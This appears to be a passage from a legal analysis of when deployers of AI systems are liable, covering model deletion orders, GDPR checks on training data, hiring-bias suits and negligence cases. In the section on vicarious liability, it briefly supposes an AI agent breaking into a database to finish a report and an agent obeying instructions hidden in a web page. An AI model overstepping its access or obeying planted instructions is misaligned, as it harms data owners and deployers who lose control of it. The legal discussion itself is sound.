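The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already treated some models as tainted. Its model deletion orders require companies to destroy models they made with unlawfully obtained data. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

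The 2021 Everalbum case did more to establish the remedy. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. It had also used millions of faces from their photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with its users' face data. This was stricter than Mukherjee and Chang's test, since even a small contribution from the photos was enough to require deletion.

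In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the doorbell company Ring agreed to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. Later that year the FTC imposed the same deletion remedy on a deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

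Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended deletion by arguing that companies should not profit from data they collected illegally or from algorithms built with it. Her argument is close to the reasoning in *Silverthorne*, and deletion avoids the third-party problem because the order applies to the wrongdoer. But most of these orders were settlements, so they give courts little guidance on when deletion is justified. They also concerned deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers, and an author whose books a developer pirated cannot obtain such an order from the FTC.

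Copyright owners have asked courts to order the destruction of models. Mukherjee and Chang list complaints seeking this by Getty Images against Stability AI, and by The New York Times and the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. US copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, so these requests depend partly on whether a model counts as a copy. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models, and its customers could keep using the models.

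The Everalbum order did not require Paravision's business customers to pay or delete anything, but they risked the product changing or no longer working. Paravision said it had already released a newer model made without the Ever photos, which spared customers much of the disruption. A customer whose supplier had no replacement ready would have lost the service and could only have sought compensation under its contract.

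An order requiring a developer to delete a model does not by itself bind a customer who acted independently, so a deployer that downloaded the weights may still have a working copy. Keeping that copy could expose the deployer to other claims, and the order would make it difficult for the deployer to claim it did not know the training was unlawful.

The employer would probably learn of a deletion order from its vendor, which would have to replace the model behind the same interface. The applicants' rankings could change overnight. If the employer had tested the old system for discrimination, it would need to test the new one before relying on it.

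## Must a deployer check whether personal data was used lawfully in training?

European data protection law affects deployers more directly than the rules on accomplices, stolen goods or tainted evidence, because it applies to anyone who uses personal data, whoever first collected it. The main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost any use of data, including storing or viewing it, so an employer that ranks applicants with an AI system is a controller of the applicants' data. A controller must have a legal ground for its processing and be able to show that it has one. It is less clear whether the employer must also check how the developer handled the personal data used to train the model.

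In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which guides the national authorities but does not bind courts. The opinion deals only with cases where the developer had no legal ground for training on personal data. It does not cover other breaches, such as failing to tell people that their data was used.

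### Three situations

Sometimes the developer also runs the model. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on people's private messages without a legal ground, the model retains some of the messages, and the company then offers the chatbot to the public. An authority can order the company to erase the messages, which also stops the company using them in the chatbot. If there is no such order, the EDPB wants authorities to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use, partly by asking whether training and running the chatbot served separate purposes. If the company's legal ground for running the chatbot is "legitimate interest", it must weigh its own aims against the interests of the people concerned. The unlawful training then counts against the company, because people may not expect it to keep using data it had no right to process.

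The result is different if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later users. If a deployer gives the model new personal data, such as CVs, the GDPR applies to the deployer's use of that data, but the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. The authority can still act against the developer for the training. The EDPB warns that asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough, so authorities must examine the evidence.

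Most deployers use another company's model, which may still contain personal data. If it does, an authority should examine the developer's training and the deployer's use separately, since each controller is responsible for its own processing. Unlawful training does not automatically make the deployer's use unlawful, but the authority should consider whether the deployer made an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer built the model.

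### What an appropriate assessment covers

The EDPB expects the deployer to consider where the training data came from, and in particular whether it came from a data breach, such as a hacked customer database. The deployer should also find out whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the GDPR, because the EDPB says a deployer "could not ignore" such a finding. The deployer is not expected to inspect the training data itself. The EDPB's list is not exhaustive, but it mostly covers facts that a deployer could learn from the developer, the press or a regulator's website.

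When a controller erases someone's data because it processed the data unlawfully, the GDPR generally requires it to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data. The EDPB thinks this duty may apply between a developer and a deployer. A deployer that receives such a notice would find it hard to claim later that it knew of no problem.

How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people whose data the developer used in training. A public chatbot that answers questions about named individuals might reveal a stranger's illness or old address. A tool that sorts invoices is much less likely to do so, even if it uses the same model. The chatbot's deployer should therefore ask more questions and keep fuller records of the answers. Filters that block personal data in the output reduce the risk, especially if the deployer cannot bypass them.

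The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to sign a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. A deployer may not be able to rely on this declaration alone, because the EDPB allows authorities to take it into account but does not treat it as conclusive. The EDPB's position seems right, since the developer is vouching for itself and, in a long supply chain, may know little about how someone else trained the underlying model.

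It is unclear what happens to a deployer that checks carefully and finds nothing if its supplier turns out to have trained the model unlawfully. The emphasis on facts that the deployer could not ignore suggests a standard close to constructive knowledge, which would protect it. But the EDPB does not say that a careful check makes the deployer's use lawful. It also wants authorities to consider the unlawful training, including how serious the breach was, when they weigh a deployer's legitimate interest. Even an honest deployer may therefore have to redo its legitimate interest assessment when it learns of the unlawful training, and may have to stop using the model. *Data protection and training AI models*, published by Mondaq, takes the stricter view that deployers may be unable to comply with the GDPR if a third party developed their model unlawfully.

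A data protection authority can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's basic principles. People who suffer damage can claim compensation, though a controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. An authority can also order the developer to delete the model, if that is proportionate and milder steps such as retraining would not suffice.

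### Does a model hold personal data at all?

A deployer needs to check this only if the model still contains personal data, and regulators and lawyers have disagreed about whether models do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models contain none. *Do large language models store personal data* (poklaszlo, 2024) quotes the first thesis of the authority's paper, which is that merely storing a language model is not processing. A model breaks text into fragments and learns numerical relationships between them. *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024) reports the authority's view that what remains after training "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

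The Hamburg authority accepted that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data and that training must comply with the GDPR. But it concluded that unlawful training does not automatically affect use of the model, according to datenrecht.ch. On this view, every deployer of a language model is in the same position as if the developer had anonymised the model first, and the GDPR gives the deployer no reason to investigate the training.

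Five months later the EDPB rejected such a general rule. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or that users could obtain such data through their questions, even by accident. An authority must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence that they kept personal data out of the training set, or that the model withstands known methods of attack.

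Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that all large language models memorise some of their training data, so a model trained on personal data memorises some of that too, and the GDPR continues to apply after training ends. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between theirs and Hamburg's. It compares the prompt to a key, because the right prompt may draw out facts about a person that the model would not otherwise reveal. On this view, whether a model holds personal data depends on the prompts people are likely to use in each application. The same model might therefore contain personal data when it answers questions from the public but not when it sorts invoices.

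The dispute resembles the one between the London and Munich courts over whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. Hamburg looked at the form in which a model stores what it has learned, whereas the EDPB looks at what people can get out of it. The EDPB's approach makes more sense for a law meant to protect people, because someone whose medical history a chatbot reveals is no better off because the model stored it as numbers. But this approach is harder to apply. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2024) that such fine distinctions were unrealistic, and that leaving them to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

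The Hamburg authority may have given up its position. Pesch (2025) writes in a footnote that, according to two independent sources, the authority explicitly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne over Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May 2025, the court refused to stop the training. For now, a deployer in Europe would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper as a reason to skip the assessment.

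### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, as Joshi, Brookes and Young explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. The case concerned pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. Someone with the key to the codes can identify the people, but a recipient without it may not be able to. By analogy, a model might count as containing personal data for a developer that kept the training set and can study the weights, but be anonymous for a customer that only receives a score.

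The EDPB applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), under which an organisation must consider what it could do with outside help as well as on its own. If a deployer could easily hire a specialist to extract names from a model, the deployer has the means to identify people. A licence term that forbids extraction is not enough to change that, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a ban by law. It points out that the parties can change or disregard a contract.

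The draft also offers a test that could help decide what a model contains. Suppose someone infers from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The inference is about Connor, but reveals nothing that anyone collected about him. The EDPB suggests trying to make the same inference from two versions of the data, one with the person's records and one without. If the inference can be made only with the records, it depends on that person's data. Retraining a large model once for each person would be impractical, but a developer could test a sample of people on smaller models. Where comparison is impossible, the draft lets an organisation show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

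Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so it needs a legal ground. The EDPB presumes that the ground for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. A developer that had no ground for training would therefore need to find one before anonymising its model. This requirement falls on the developer, since the 2024 Opinion lets others use the model once it is anonymous.

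Another draft from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers developers that collect training data from websites with automated tools or reuse data that someone else collected. If a developer takes a ready-made dataset from another company, each company is responsible for its own processing, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). The EDPB treats developers that buy data much as it treats deployers that buy models.

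The scraping draft would also make a deployer's check easier. According to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*, under the draft, developers that rely on an exemption from contacting people individually should publish as complete a list of their sources as possible. A deployer could read that list before signing a contract. The law firm adds that a deployer should keep monitoring what its system produces and prevent it from generating sensitive information such as health data.

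EU legislators may reduce the number of models that count as unlawfully trained. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that it would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. In April 2026 the member states opposed the new article on AI, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of the article, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

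White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states kept the existing one after the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected to the change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states added an article under which pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only as an incidental residue. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output.

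Commentators disagree about how much the article on AI would excuse. KIberblick reads it as confirming what many developers already do, while keeping the weighing of interests and people's right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that the weighing would automatically favour companies whenever they process data "in the context of AI", including data that people entered decades ago. If noyb is right, a deployer would seldom find that a developer had lacked a legal ground. On KIberblick's reading, the deployer would still have to ask how the developer had protected people's interests. The article is not yet law. The Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

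### Italy's rule on unusable data

Italy's rule is stricter than the EDPB's case-by-case approach. Article 2-decies of its data protection code bars the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. The EDPB mentions the article in a footnote as an example of national law that authorities may have to take into account. The article resembles the American exclusionary rule, which limits the use of unlawfully obtained evidence in court, but it applies to ordinary business use and leaves judges to decide under their own procedural rules whether the data can serve as evidence.

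The article has no exception for a later user who acted in good faith. If a model contains data that its developer processed unlawfully, an Italian deployer might therefore be unable to use that data even after a careful check. But the ban covers data and does not expressly extend to things made from it. A deployer of an anonymous model could argue that it uses none of the banned data, so the dispute about what models contain matters even more under the Italian rule.

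### Clearview AI's customers

Regulators and courts had dealt with customers of an unlawful AI system, Clearview AI's search engine for faces, before the EDPB wrote its Opinion. The American company built it by copying more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from.

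The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its officers also used 17 free trial accounts. It first told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it was not using Clearview, and corrected this after the theft of Clearview's client list became public. According to the Office's report, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the RCMP then reported 78 uses, while Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said it used the software mainly to find child victims of sexual abuse, but it could not account for about 85% of the searches.

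In June 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act. The Act lets federal institutions collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of their programmes or activities. The commissioner reasoned that those activities must be lawful, so an institution cannot collect information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. Otherwise, public bodies could reward suppliers that break the law. The US Supreme Court had taken a more lenient view in *Burdeau*, where it let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen.

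The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act does not expressly require it to confirm that a private supplier collected its data lawfully, and that such a duty would be unreasonable because the police are not experts in the privacy law that governs companies. It conceded that apparent unlawfulness might matter, but saw none in this case. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that all the images were publicly available. The commissioner answered that the RCMP had to inform itself about its partners' practices, and that it had not tried to verify what Clearview told it.

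The RCMP and the commissioner each had a good point. The commissioner asked Parliament to amend the Act to clarify the duty, which suggests the existing text was less clear than the finding implied. The RCMP also could not have looked up the commissioner's finding against Clearview, which was published in February 2021, seven months after the RCMP lost access to the service. But Clearview's business consisted of copying photos of strangers' faces without asking them, and a police force could have recognised the legal risk without waiting for a ruling. It could also have asked how Clearview had obtained consent, even without seeing the database.

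The RCMP nonetheless agreed to carry out the recommendations within a year. It promised to train its decision-makers, track new ways of collecting personal information and assess each one before using it, including how outside companies collect their data. It had already limited its officers' use of Clearview and set up a unit to examine new technology, so in practice it accepted much of the duty it had called unreasonable.

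In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview's software without authorisation. The police had also processed biometric data unlawfully and had not assessed the effects on privacy. The authority ordered them to train their staff, to inform, where confidentiality rules allowed, the people whose data they had sent to Clearview, and to try to have that data erased. It could fine the police for what the officers did without deciding whether Clearview had built its database lawfully.

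In the United States, people whose photographs were in Clearview's database sued Macy's, a department store chain that had allegedly run thousands of searches. They relied mainly on an Illinois statute that forbids private companies to collect, buy or otherwise obtain a person's biometric data without written consent. Victims can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. In January 2022 a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the Illinois claim, without deciding whether Macy's had broken the law. Clearview later settled the wider litigation, and in March 2025 the judge approved a deal that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company.

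In each of these cases, the claimants or regulators relied on the customer's own act of collecting information, processing biometric data or obtaining it without consent, so they did not need accessory liability. The timing of Clearview's copying did not matter either, because each customer acted unlawfully, or allegedly did so, when it ran a search. The Dutch authority took the same approach in September 2024, when it fined Clearview €30.5 million and warned that Dutch organisations using the service could also expect heavy fines.

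However, Clearview is an unusually easy case. Its customers received the photographs it had copied, so there was no dispute about whether the product contained personal data. In the *Silvaco* analogy, they got the stolen recipe along with the pie. A customer of a language model may receive no information about anyone in the training data, so the Clearview cases are little help in deciding whether that customer is liable.

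### The employer's assessment

Suppose the employer with the CV-screening system recruits in Germany. It decides to rank applicants and chooses the software, so it is the controller for the applicants' data. The vendor normally processes CVs on the employer's behalf. The company that trained the language model is a separate controller for the training. The employer needs a legal ground for ranking applicants regardless of how the model was trained.

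The employer should next ask whether the model contains personal data, and whether its own use involves any of it. A general-purpose language model probably contains some facts about real people, but the employer sees only ranked lists of its own applicants and cannot ask the model about anyone else. It therefore has a good argument, on VISCHER's approach and perhaps under *EDPS v SRB*, that it processes no personal data from the training set. It should still get evidence for this from the vendor, because the EDPB does not accept an unsupported claim of anonymity.

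If the evidence is weak, the employer should assume that the model contains personal data and make the assessment before it signs the contract. The check can be short, because the system is unlikely to reveal anything about the people in the training data and the risk to them is therefore low. The employer can ask the vendor which model it uses, read the developer's published list of sources, and search for data breaches and rulings against the developer. It should keep a record of its findings, because a controller must be able to prove compliance. The vendor's declaration under the AI Act would belong in that record but could not replace it. Unfair rejection of applicants is a much greater risk, but addressing it requires testing the rankings.

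The newspaper story eight months later gives the employer a reason to check again, starting with what the developer took. Pirated novels mainly raise a copyright problem, whereas memoirs, biographies or leaked personnel files also contain data about real people. The employer should put the allegation to the vendor in writing and reconsider its assessment in light of the reply. It need not stop using the system immediately, because a press report is not a finding by an authority or court.

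If an authority later finds that the developer had no legal ground for the training, the employer would have to weigh its interest in fast recruitment against the seriousness of the breach and any remaining risk to the people in the training data. It might be able to justify continuing to use the system while the vendor switches to another model, if the system has good filters and produces no free text. An employer in Milan would find this harder to justify, because under the Italian rule it could not use any unlawfully processed data that the model still contained.

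## When does a deployer answer for what the system does in use?

A deployer is easier to hold liable for something unlawful the system does in use than for the way the developer trained it. People harmed by the training struggle to hold the deployer liable, because that wrong was usually over before the deployer began using the model. When the harm comes from use, it happens in the deployer's own business, and the deployer chose the system, decided what to use it for and could have switched it off. An applicant whom the CV-screening system marks down because of her sex can sue the employer without knowing who trained the model or on what data.

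The evidence is also easier to find, because the employer holds the applications, the scores and the list of people it interviewed, and a court can order it to disclose these records. The applicant must still identify a rule that the employer broke, and rules differ in how much fault they require.

### Duties that stay with the deployer

Discrimination law often requires no fault. In the United States, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job. Suppose the CV-screening system puts forward 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women. The women's success rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. The employer would have to justify the system even if it had never noticed the gap.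 British law has a similar rule on "indirect discrimination", and the Equality Act 2010 also makes an employer liable for what its agents do with its authority, whether or not it knew.

Employers cannot avoid these duties by outsourcing the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on AI hiring software, starts from this rule, although the defendant is the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was hired for none. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another job allegedly had the same requirements as the one he was already doing for that company as a contractor.

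In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor is not an "employer" under the discrimination statutes. The statutes also cover an employer's agents, and she held that a company becomes one if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the program isn't involved in deciding whom to hire.

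Judge Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor was liable as the employers' agent. The employers' ignorance would protect them from the claim that requires intent, but applicants could still sue them for disparate impact.

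The judge let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects does not prove an intent to discriminate. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination, since Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim against Workday. In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A disability claim also survived, which alleges that the software can treat gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of illness. Duane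 Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* adds that the judge rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. Under California law, an agent can be liable for its own discrimination.

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also says that applicants reported the same mixture of rejection and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of these features as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided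 whether the software discriminates.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its best defence is therefore that its customers, the employers, made those decisions, but none of them is a defendant. Mobley had a practical reason to sue Workday, the only company involved in all his applications. Applicants also rarely know which employers use AI, which may help explain why there has been so little litigation against employers, as Claims Journal reports.

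Two developments have eased the legal pressure on American employers. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Judge Lin took the opposite view in 2024, and HR Dive reports that Workday raised the point again in January 2026. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That order doesn't prevent private claims like Mobley's.

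English law has another kind of duty that a deployer can't pass on. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for any negligence by the contractor's staff, because it had taken charge of a vulnerable child and handed part of its own duty to someone else. The same reasoning covers hospital patients, so a hospital may have to pay damages if it hires an outside company to read scans and the company's radiologist carelessly misses a tumour.

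A hospital's liability is less clear if an AI system misses a tumour. The rule in *Woodland* makes a hospital liable for someone else's negligence, but not for every error in treatment. If nobody was careless in building, choosing or using the system, the patient may have no claim. The patient would then be less protected than one whose tumour was missed by a tired radiologist.

### Carelessness in choosing and supervising a system

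Where no stricter duty applies, a claimant usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the deployer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable organisation and so caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula, under which a defendant is careless to omit a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

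Hacker and Holweg give an example that suits the formula. A factory connects a language model to its maintenance manuals so that engineers can query them. The manuals are out of date, and a wrong answer puts a worker in danger. Suppose that keeping the manuals current costs £10,000 a year, and that failing to do so creates a 2% yearly chance of an accident costing £2 million. The expected loss is £40,000 a year, so the factory is negligent if it doesn't keep them current. The model's developer would have a strong defence, because it never saw the manuals. Hacker and Holweg think a developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from how a customer applies its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

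They therefore want the developer to test the model in general conditions and the deployer to test the adapted system in the setting where it will be used. Good results from the developer's test do not replace the deployer's own. For example, an insurer's chatbot that learned from the company's past decisions might discriminate against certain customers even though the original model did not.

American regulators have already acted against a deployer that had not tested its system. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought facial recognition technology from two outside vendors and used it in some of its shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff acted on them by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave or calling the police. They stopped and searched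 an 11-year-old girl, and they called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture that employees described as showing a white woman with blonde hair.

Most of the alleged failures were Rite Aid's own. It did not ask the first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and it ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false matches. It filled its database with blurred and badly lit pictures, against its own rules. Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so the company couldn't tell how often the system was wrong. Some errors should have been obvious. One person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.

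The first vendor's contract with Rite Aid disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Such a clause may decide which of the two companies bears a loss, but it doesn't bind a customer whom guards throw out of a shop. The disclaimer also weakened Rite Aid's position, because a vendor that won't vouch for its product's accuracy has warned the buyer to check it.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid ended in a settlement that banned the chain from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, as Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The FTC relied on a federal ban on unfair business practices, which gives victims no right to sue. Its complaint is still a useful guide to what a reasonable deployer should do, because nearly all the steps it lists, such as testing, training staff and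 recording errors, would also matter in a negligence claim.

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, did lead to damages. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt looked at Air Canada's website for a flight to Toronto. According to Hong and Foster, the airline's chatbot said that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying, but the page it linked to said that the airline did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for a refund within a week and did not get it.

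Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what an agent, servant or representative told customers, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners breaks this into five elements: the airline owed the customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, the statement was untrue, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages at $650.88.

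*Moffatt* came from an online small-claims tribunal whose decisions bind no other court, although it is often cited as though it settled the law on chatbots. Hedley (2024), in a comment titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* and written days after the ruling, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal said the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not explain what reasonable care would have involved. A deployer that had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions might win a similar case. It would be wiser not to depend on winning, since the deployer could avoid most such losses by honouring what the chatbot promised.

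California has since banned the argument that Air Canada tried. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and the section took effect at the start of 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes it as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology develops.

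The section removes one defence but does not create a new basis for liability. A claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. Courts will have to separate the forbidden defence that the agent decided to act by itself from permitted ones, such as that nobody could have foreseen an agent would act that way. Deployers will often rely on the same facts for both.

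### Should an AI agent count as an employee?

Companies are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. If the law treated an AI agent in the same way, a claimant would no longer need to show that a manager was careless. But vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one because it has no legal personality. A court or legislature would therefore have to judge the system's act as though a person had done it.

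Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that, because AI systems lack intentions in the legal sense, the law should measure what the systems do against objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

Mukherjee and Chang find an older model in Roman law. An enslaved person had no legal personality, but could trade with a fund called a *peculium* that the master had set aside. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for other transactions made in running the fund. A modern version might make a deployer liable without limit for what it told an AI agent to do, and up to the agent's budget for the agent's other actions.

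*Operational Agency* more cautiously suggests that courts treat the goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence of how careful its developer and deployer were. This could help a claimant who can't otherwise show what went wrong inside the system. But the proposal still depends on human fault, so it would not help a patient harmed by a system that everyone had built and used with care.

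The best argument for vicarious liability is that replacing people with software should not leave the public worse off. If a company dismisses ten claims handlers and gives their work to an AI agent, then without vicarious liability, anyone the agent wrongs would lose a claim they would have had against the company before. Judge Lin similarly warned in *Mobley* that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut discrimination law. The deployer also profits from the agent's work and can limit what the agent has access to.

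An opponent could answer that a deployer often has less control over an agent than over an employee, because it can't train the agent as it likes and the developer may change the model overnight. On this view, the developer looks more like an independent contractor, and customers are generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. A separate objection comes from Blycha and colleagues, who warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose their own registration system as the answer, so they have a stake in the problem, but their point about insurance doesn't depend on that system.

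Employers are also not vicariously liable when an employee acts outside the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge against the company. This limit would rarely protect the deployer of an AI agent, because an agent that breaks into a database to finish a report is still doing the task it was given. An agent that obeys instructions an outsider has hidden in a web page would be a closer parallel to the auditor, but even then a claimant could argue that the deployer should not have let the agent read untrusted pages while it had access to sensitive files.

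No major legal system has clearly adopted vicarious liability for AI agents. For now, a deployer is liable mainly for its own negligence and for breaching stricter statutory duties.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act gives deployers duties of their own, which national authorities enforce with fines. It creates no general right to compensation, although a breach could help a claimant prove negligence under national law. The duties depend on how the system is used. Some already apply, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the largest group.

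| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with fines since 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment (Articles 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

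Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scoring people's social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment, and predicting crime from personality profiles alone. Several of the bans cover use as well as sale, so a deployer can break them with a product it bought in good faith. For example, if an employer switched on a feature that claimed to read candidates' emotions in video interviews, it would breach the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when it sets the fine.

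One ban concerns how developers build a system. Nobody may sell or use AI that creates or expands a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban clearly covers a company that runs the scraper. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who only searches the finished database, as Clearview's customers did. Data protection law may still apply to that customer.

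Article 26 sets out the main duties for deployers of high-risk systems. From December 2027 the employer will have to:

- follow the developer's instructions for use, and make sure that any data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- give the oversight of the system to people with the training and authority to overrule it
- tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
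- monitor the system. If the employer has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

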